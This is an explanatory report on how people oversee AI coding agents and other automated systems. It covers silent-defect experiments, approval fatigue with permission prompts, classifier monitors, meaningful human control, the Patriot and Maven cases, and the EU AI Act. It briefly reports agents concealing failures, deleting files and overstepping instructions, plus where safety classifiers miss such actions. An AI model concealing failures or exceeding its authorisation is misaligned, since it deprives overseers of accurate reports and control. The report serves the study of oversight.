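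Watching agents work may have become more common since then. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% reported watching the agent's output and stepping in when necessary. But people who only occasionally glance at the output can also answer yes to a question about whether they ever do this.

Finally, she reviews the function. The developers talked about this kind of oversight most, and how carefully they reviewed depended on the code. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing is slow because the programmer didn't write the code. She may also have to start over after every correction, since the agent can change other lines while fixing the one she flagged.

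### Shortcuts in place of full review

Few of the developers could afford to review everything this way, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that they used instead. All four could let a mistake with the gym's refunds through:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. The plan may say that refunds reduce the balance when the code ignores them.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. If no test includes a refund, the tests will pass.
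- They skimmed summaries, file lists and the names of functions. A function called "calculate balance" looks right whether or not it handles refunds.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line, and the lines "looked legit".

One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Comparing their answers helps if the agents make different mistakes, but an ambiguous request could mislead both in the same way.

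The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the earlier calculation of when a check is worth the effort partly supports that view. A developer may be right to skim a prototype, for example. In Wu and colleagues' survey, though, half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to agree (a correlation of .24). This is one of the few signs from real agent users that high workload and weak review go together, although it doesn't show which causes which.

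### An experiment with hidden mistakes

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) planted mistakes in an agent's code to measure how many get past these shortcuts, something interviews can't show. The 36 participants all knew basic Python, and most rated themselves intermediate. Each completed six short tasks in two rounds of three, using an agent to write one function per task. One task was to write a billing function much like the gym's.

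Each round had three tasks. The agent's code was correct in one task. In another, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting their work. In the remaining task, the failure was visible because the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

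Participants readily spotted the faulty code when the failure was visible, meaning the software reported it and wouldn't let them continue. They fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The table shows how far they got.

| Silent-defect tasks in which the participant… | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Total (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| checked something beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
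| checked a risk specific to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| produced evidence that could expose the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| fixed the defect | 10 | 18 | 28 |

The last row includes two defects that participants fixed without a targeted check.

Participants checked the agent's work in nearly every task, so complete neglect explains few of the misses. In 23 tasks, however, their checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. The billing function ignored refunds. Running an example without refunds could not reveal this defect, and neither could a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance, but she would still have had to realise that it should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced output that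 exposed the defect but did not recognise it.

Dissanayake and colleagues use the results to separate three things that people might mean by oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants believed they had evaluated the work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect, which is close to oversight quality as defined earlier, except that it leaves out how they treated correct code. (A participant couldn't score a success just by being suspicious of everything, because she had to repair the right fault.)

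Confidence was a poor guide to effective oversight. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only for comparing one person's reviews with each other, so a manager would learn little from comparing ratings across a team. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

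Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of review would have caught the rest. Participants who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time without typing (62% against 43%). They may have been reading or thinking, which would appear as inactivity in a record of clicks and keystrokes.

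Success rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their first three solutions. A larger share of their checks led to a correct diagnosis, although they did not check more often. Python beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

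### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person recalled that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, and that this had "snapped me out of it". The experiment gave some support to the idea that seeing an AI fail helps people catch later errors for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between (p = .046).

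Only six people had the correct task in between, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. The size of the drop also raises doubt. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure made them more alert, raising that rate to 50%, and the effect then wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but for these six people it fell to 9%. A correct result might have made them more complacent than they were at the start, or they might have been worse at finding defects. The rise from 39% to 50%, which would show a benefit from visible failures, is small for a sample of this size.

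The tasks were also short, and nothing depended on the answers. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that she would check more in serious work. On the other hand, a real project has far more code to inspect, with no guarantee that a third of it contains a planted defect. The 39% figure is better evidence of how review goes wrong than of how many mistakes professionals miss.

### Permission requests and approval fatigue

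Reviewing finished code cannot restore a file the agent has already deleted. Many agents therefore stop during the run to ask permission before risky actions, an approach called management by consent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

These figures alone don't prove approval fatigue. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97. In the August figures, users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But rejecting a plan may just be the easiest way to ask for a revision.

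An experiment in the same article gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people. The testers who had already answered 50 requests may have included more people who click through quickly. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. And Anthropic was making the case for its auto mode, in which a language-model classifier decides on most requests instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if developers with something at stake refused three times as many dangerous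 commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

Some people also say that they don't read agents' permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners after interviewing 18 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

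Paying more attention would not always help users review an agent's work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and the approval request was uninformative in 31. For example, a request to run a set-up script gives the script's name but not what it will do to the user's files, so a user could read it carefully and still not know whether to agree.

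### Less supervision or more selective supervision

Experienced users approve more automatically, but they also interrupt more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Meanwhile, interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

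Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users supervise selectively, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. A less favorable explanation is that experienced users may have stopped looking at most of what the agent does and interrupt more for other reasons.

Some answers in Salerno and colleagues' survey support selective supervision. Of the respondents, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents while the agents were working. A developer who quickly approves a request to read a file but stops to check a request to delete one is using her attention sensibly.

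Other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers relax in one place to concentrate on another. If they did, those who gave their agents more freedom should have had more safeguards or examined risky actions more closely. Wu and colleagues found that developers who granted more autonomy used no more safeguards than others and approved more actions without close review. Developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly more careful about actions. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the rest for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, and approving a familiar action without close review can be reasonable, but if developers choose well where to concentrate, those with more at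 stake should not be less careful.

The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Not every interruption catches an error. In Anthropic's data, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that the product's default settings steer new users towards approving each step. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

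Interruptions and approvals protect against different mistakes. If the agent starts restructuring the gym's whole billing program when the programmer asked for one function, she can stop it after a minute and lose little. If it deletes the payment records, it finishes before she can react, but requiring her approval first can prevent the deletion. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey mostly intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). About a third intervened because an agent was about to run a risky command.

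Experienced users probably do supervise selectively, in that they have moved their attention from individual actions to the direction of the work. They may lose little by this if people catch as few dangerous commands as the paid testers did. Nobody has measured whether experienced users catch more of the agent's errors than they did as beginners. In the experiment with silent defects, frequent users of agents were no better at finding the defects than other participants. This hints that practice with agents changes how people supervise without making them much better at it, but the experiment had only 36 participants.

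### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them, and that current agents contribute to this decline. They conclude that developers should take the mental demands on the overseer as seriously as the agent's capability. The evidence is much stronger for some of their five main premises than for others.

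| Premise | Direct evidence from people overseeing agents |
|---|---|
| Someone has to oversee agents while they run, because earlier testing and later review miss errors | Partial |
| Agents produce more than a person can follow | Yes, mostly self-reports |
| People respond with shortcuts and habitual approval | Yes, including experiments |
| Continued use of AI wears away the skills that oversight needs | Almost none |
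| Training on people's approvals makes agents harder to oversee | None |

The case for oversight during the run starts from the fact that agents choose their own steps, so nobody can list and test every sequence of actions in advance, and some actions are irreversible by the time anyone sees the result. The experiment with silent defects confirms that people miss errors in finished work, but it doesn't show that they would catch the same errors by watching the agent work. A programmer who watches the agent write the billing function sees the same code she would see afterwards, with less time to think about it.

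Agents probably produce too much for people to follow. Mitchell and colleagues point to the plans, reasoning, tool requests and messages that an agent generates during a run, often quickly and in several places. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-written code. Most (83%) said that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written ranked as the most demanding activity, another instance of verification load.

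The evidence is strongest for the shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues rely here on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which are not fully independent evidence because Samir Passi co-wrote both papers. But different teams ran the experiments with planted defects and dangerous commands, and their results support the same conclusion.

The slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" depends mostly on the premise about skills, which has the weakest support from research on agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on doctors and other professionals who use automation, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. None of these people were overseeing an agent. The closest to direct evidence is a remark by one of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees, who felt that her coding skills were "getting rusty" because she generated everything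 with AI. The colonoscopy study described earlier makes a loss of skill plausible, but researchers would have to follow developers for months or years to show it.

This premise also treats two activities as one, though they may have opposite effects. A programmer who stops writing code loses practice at writing it, but one who reads an agent's code closely, finds faults and later learns what she missed is practising the skill that oversight requires. Participants in the silent-defect experiment resolved 28% of the defects at first and 51% after a single round of feedback. The experiment covered only one session, and ordinary work rarely reveals the mistakes everyone missed, but the result suggests that the problem is overseeing without feedback, or without really looking, rather than oversight itself. Similarly, if fatigue led the testers to approve more dangerous commands after 50 requests,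 they may have recovered by the next morning.

The premise about training describes a loop that can arise without anyone intending it. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads smoothly. The agent's developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next version on it. The new version writes plans that are smoother and easier to skim, so overseers check them less closely, and their approvals become an even worse guide to quality. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", which is fair because they can point to research in which people preferred and trusted flattering chatbots, and to agents that concealed their failures, but not to an agent that became harder to oversee because of careless approvals. The loop would also be weaker wherever developers score an agent's work by independent tests instead of by whether the user accepted it.

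### Objections and replies

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while following a plan in progress. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. This shows that adapting to agents is harder, but not that it won't happen. Experienced users have already adapted in some way by shifting from approvals to interruptions, but judging whether that is an improvement would require the missing figures for errors caught.

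Another objection is that better tools, with clearer explanations and records, will solve this problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and some of their remedies are tools. But they point out that an explanation helps only someone who reads it critically, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface prevents the exhaustion of a long session. Two findings support this reply. Five participants didn't recognise a defect even though the evidence was on their screens, and some participants did better in the second round although their tools hadn't changed.

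The last objection is that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also doubt that training on people's preferences can fix the problem, because people often prefer the confident, agreeable output that makes them check less.

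A more modest version of this objection, that an automatic checker only has to do better than a human one to replace it, is harder to answer. For dangerous commands, Anthropic's classifier did far better than the testers. However, in a test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, it let 17% through. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. This suggests that a person is still needed to judge what the user authorised. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes knows whether she meant it to overwrite the project's history, while the classifier has to infer this.

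## What meaningful human control asks of the person in control

A tester who approves a dangerous command after fifty harmless ones could have refused it, but it is less clear whether she was in control of it. People have argued about this question mostly in connection with weapons. Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the principle that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force, and many governments endorsed it before anyone had worked out what it required.

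### Two accounts of control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful human control. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but may not know what the button does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, called tracking and tracing.

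Tracking means that what the system does would change if the relevant human reasons or facts changed. The system includes the people who work with it. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background. Its answers were right as long as the wolves stood in snow. The ambulance program has a similar fault if its route stays the same when the city closes the bridge. But if the dispatcher reliably notices closures and changes the route, she and the program together track the facts. Poor oversight would then mean a loss of control as well as more mistakes.

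Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is in control in this case because no one person meets both requirements.

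On this account, a person doesn't have to approve every action. A commander might keep control by using a weapon only where it works, and engineers might keep a self-driving car under control by giving it a lane without cyclists. Others, including the robotics critic Peter Asaro, insist that someone must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. If Asaro is wrong, an ambulance service could let its program dispatch ambulances unsupervised on ordinary nights, provided someone knows when it fails and switches it off in time.

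The person in control would have a demanding job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy, the likely presence of civilians, whether the enemy could take over the software and whether staff could switch the weapon off immediately. Saxon warns that considering these factors adds to a general's "already taxed mental capacity". Exercising control earlier moves this workload to someone else and may not reduce it.

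Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus on the individual overseer and argue that she is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to the dispatcher. The evidence on how planning assistance affects them comes mostly from the experiments described earlier.

| Condition | What the dispatcher needs | How planning assistance helps | How it harms |
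|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that can really prevent the harm | A new plan is ready within seconds of her rejecting the old one | A veto window can close before she has looked |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation and of what her options would do | It collects positions and drive times in one place | She learns less than by planning, and may anchor on the machine's plan |
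| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive and act on her decision | It can relieve overload on a busy night | Long quiet periods and repeated approvals wear down attention |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to prevent harm, with due regard for other interests | It may leave more time for the work she cares about | Employers may reward her for keeping up with the machine |

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for preventing the harm, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. For instance, a dispatcher needs to know enough about tonight's routes, but not everything.

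Evidence on the fourth condition is thin, and the employer determines much of what affects an overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager whose duty to choose the best candidates can conflict with the duty to check the AI's ranking for unfairness. They also suggest that an overseer who must write a report whenever she overrules the AI may do so less often, even when she suspects a mistake.

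An employer can grant formal authority in a job description, but the person needs time, information and attention to use it. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that can't make a relevant difference, such as pressing a broken stop button, a "pseudo-option". A working control can be nearly as useless when, for example, a programmer gets an uninformative permission request. She has the causal power to approve or refuse it but lacks the epistemic access to judge which to do. Someone may also have full authority over ten machines when her fan-out, the number she can manage effectively at once, is only three.

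### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot is a missile defence system whose software tracks and classifies objects in the air. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot battery's radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at the crew. They sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment for answering had failed, most likely because it lost power, and the aircraft's crew didn't know. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired under their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified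 the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The crew had causal power, since they could have held their fire, and nothing in the summary suggests bad intentions. They had much less epistemic access. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second method of identifying friendly aircraft. As for self-control, they had a minute to question a warning that they were about to be hit. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

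Patriot also failed the tracking condition. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending to land met those criteria. Tracing failed much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviewed the shootdowns for the Army Research Laboratory and found that earlier tests had shown the software misclassifying objects. The crews' training and procedures never included this warning.

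A second Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American batteries during the invasion. Nine successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, according to a report summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, so the two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties.

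Both figures are correct, but a crew can use only the first to judge how far to trust an instruction to fire. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, a system can identify almost every aircraft correctly and still be wrong about nearly a fifth of the targets it engages. In the 11 engagements, only one target was taken for an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. The crew could not have known these figures in advance, but their commanders knew that the sky would be full of friendly aircraft.

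The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley adds that soldiers must really make the decision, since accepting the machine's recommendation uncritically isn't effective supervision. But the Board also says that largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks, when a crew that stops to think might be killed. An extra approval step would not have saved the Tornado, because the people who shot it down were already the ones deciding whether to fire. Better communications or narrower criteria might have saved it.

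### Battle plans from AI

The US Air Force has been testing software that comes closer to planning assistance. In its DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), companies build AI tools for military staff over about two weeks and compare the results with those of people working without AI. The second trial, in summer 2025, covered matching weapons to targets. The third, that September, covered whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route with its refuelling and escorts.

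| | People alone | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Second trial: time | about 16 min | about 8 sec |
| Second trial: options | 3 | 10 |
| Third trial: time | about 19 min | under 1 min |
| Third trial: valid options | 48% | 97% for the best tools |

The figures for the second trial come from Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, instead reports that the machines generated 30 times as many options as people did, with similar accuracy. It adds that one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and that a single change to the algorithm could have raised this above 90%. The figures for the third trial come from Henley's (2026) Air Force article, *Human-machine teaming in battle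 management*.

If the third trial's figures hold up, they are a strong reason to use the best tools. A planner who picked one of those tools' options at random would get a bad one about 3% of the time, while more than half of the options people came up with were bad. Anyone who wants a human to make the final decision has to explain what that person adds.

The person in control might add knowledge that the software lacks. General Claude said that some of the machine's options in the second trial were not viable, such as using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The third trial doesn't show that the developers have fixed this problem, because its simulation did not fully include weather, and people added effects such as closed airfields by hand.

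The published results also don't include how many of the bad options the operators caught. When people in the operators' profession made their own plans in the test, less than half of those plans were valid. Spotting a bad plan may be easier than producing a good one in a hurry, but researchers would have to plant faults in the machine's plans to find out.

Having more options doesn't necessarily give the overseer more control. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, reading 6,000 solutions would take nearly 17 hours. Software can make a shortlist, since a commander needs only one good solution, but she then also depends on the software to leave out the right ones. If each of ten shortlisted solutions has an independent 3% chance of being invalid, there is a 26% chance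 that at least one is invalid.

Researchers have collected workload data during the trials. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the Air Force laboratory's lead for a later trial as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can free an operator's mental capacity. It probably can, but as in the driving studies, operators may not use the freed capacity to supervise.

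### Maven and the strike on Minab

The US military used AI for targeting on a large scale in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces hit over 1,000 targets in a single day. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

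Nobody outside the government can yet say with confidence why. Press reports citing American officials give three causes: old intelligence, ignored warnings, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir denies there is any evidence of a fault in its software, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but it had not published them by 26 November.

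The three reported causes would be different failures of control. If the intelligence was out of date and nobody involved could have known, even a careful reviewer might have approved the strike. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, the knowledge existed but didn't reach anyone able and willing to act on it. If people approved the target because the system had proposed it, that would be automation bias. All three could be true at once.

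The pace of the strikes doesn't settle the question either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but with 50 reviewers at work around the clock, each target could get 72 minutes of review. Staff may also have examined many targets before the war. To judge whether the reviewers had enough time, investigators would need to know how many there were and what else they had to do.

Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). His first point is about formal authority, which the Patriot crew also had.

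### Who relies too much on AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use AI advice in a security decision. About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most.

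In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, a little knowledge of AI was associated with more automation bias, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a short course will prepare an overseer. But the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it doesn't show that teaching people a little about AI increases their automation bias. The participants were also members of the public rather than officers, and their mistakes couldn't cause a real crash. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people became better at spotting a machine's errors after training that exposed them to such errors. The Patriot crews' training included too little of this exposure.

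### What the rules demand

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those used in hiring and some used in policing. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

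- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or overrule its output
- intervene or stop it safely

The article was due to apply from August 2026. The EU's later amendments, known as the digital omnibus, set the date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

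The list covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well. Sterz and colleagues note that it includes understanding the system's output but not its input, though the input matters just as much when a program plans with an outdated map. They also find it odd that the list singles out automation bias but omits exhaustion and motivation. Being aware of a bias may not help much, just as urging Mackworth's observers to pay attention did not.

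The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. It doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control" or require a person to approve each attack.

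Neither rule clearly covers a system like Maven. The AI Act exempts AI used only for military purposes. The directive is about weapon systems, and planning assistance like Maven can influence a decision to kill without being a weapon, because it proposes targets that people then attack by other means.

### Whether rules can supply the abilities they assume

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compares what 41 policies expect of people with research on what people do. He concludes that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies call for. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because a human will supposedly catch the errors. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm and show that its staff can oversee it. The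 public would then have a chance to review the case.

A rule that requires an overseer can also require better working conditions for that person. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, so Hallsworth's complaint that the Act doesn't address whether overseers will have the skills for the job isn't quite right. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations that use AI agents to rotate overseers and train them to recognise fatigue. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that a motivating, satisfying job could make overseers more likely to have intentions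 that fit their role.

This is a good reply to the claim that oversight can never work, but it doesn't answer Green's demand for evidence. An employer can provide training, support and a second reviewer and still not know whether its staff catch the errors. It would have to test them, and it wouldn't learn much from a small test. If a dispatcher stops 16 of 20 planted bad plans, as in the earlier example, the 95% confidence interval for her hit rate runs from about 56% to 94%. A regulator who required a hit rate of at least 75% couldn't tell from this result whether she had met the standard.

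There are also some conditions that no employer can provide. An army can deliver the communications equipment and teach crews about false alarms, but it can't make an incoming missile take longer than a minute to arrive. When the time is fixed, most of the control has to come earlier, from the people who set the software's criteria and decide where to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows for this, unlike a rule that covers only the person at the console.

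### Blame without control

A rule that names an overseer who can't really oversee may still determine whom people blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and those who built it. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447, where the pilots are easier to blame than the displays and training that contributed.

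The Patriot case partly fits. The general who asked for Hawley's review was worried about operators' "lack of vigilance", and the project took its name from that phrase. But Hawley warned against putting too much blame on the operators, who had to some extent done what the Army trained them to do. He traced the problem to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The British inquiry likewise listed several contributory factors, from the software's criteria to the planning of flight routes, and noted that the crew had followed their rules. An inquiry can avoid creating a crumple zone if it examines decisions made long before the accident.

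Overseers seem to notice when they have no real control. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the crash than those who had one. Their judgement seems fair, but it also suggests a practical problem, since an overseer who feels that the outcome isn't up to her has less reason to pay attention.

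Overseers can still be to blame. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this kind of reasoning to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A programmer who turned on automatic approval, knowing that her agent could delete files, can't excuse herself by saying that the deletion happened too fast to stop. But if a dispatcher missed the closed bridge because her manager gave her more plans than anyone could check, the earlier choice was the manager's, unless she could have refused the arrangement or warned someone about it and didn't.

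## Designs that lower workload and keep people able to intervene

If a dispatcher would otherwise have more plans than she can check, her manager can redesign the job. Some designs aim to help her catch errors without adding to her workload, for instance by showing why the program chose a route or by sending her fewer plans. Others add work on purpose, because people learn about a situation by working on it. The manager can also change the dispatcher's duties during the shift or occasionally test whether she still notices mistakes.

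### Showing the machine's reasons

Researchers call a system transparent if its display shows what it is doing and why. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent versions of a system. Many of the displays added information in steps, starting with the system's current plan, then its reasoning, and then its predictions and their uncertainty.

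Workload rose in only two of the experiments that measured it and stayed the same or fell in the others, even though extra information takes effort to read. The benefit was clearest in tasks like the dispatcher's, where people judged a machine's proposals. In one such experiment, people with more transparent displays accepted more of the good proposals and rejected more of the bad ones, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. Situation awareness improved in some experiments and didn't change in others.

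Transparency had mixed results in experiments with licensed nuclear operators. When displays showed what the automation was doing next to each piece of equipment, operators responded faster to faults and reported less workload. But when an automated agent ran the start-up of a whole plant and separate screens showed its activities, operators noticed fewer problems in the plant and verified less, perhaps because they watched the agent instead of the plant.

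Most participants in the reviewed experiments weren't experts in the task, but *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 US Army aviators. They juggled several tasks in a simulator, and automation could take over some of the tasks depending on the aviators' estimated workload. Displays that explained the automation's state and reasons greatly raised workload (η² = .35), and the aviators understood and anticipated the situation better without them.

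The kind of information a display shows may matter more than the amount. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes research in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended ways to avoid collisions. After a run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. All the participants had the usual radar display, which shows traffic from above, and half also had a side view that showed altitudes. Those with the side view handled this first failure much better than the others, did slightly better in routine work and knew more about the airspace when questioned. The side view mainly showed the situation that the advice addressed, so people could check the advice themselves.

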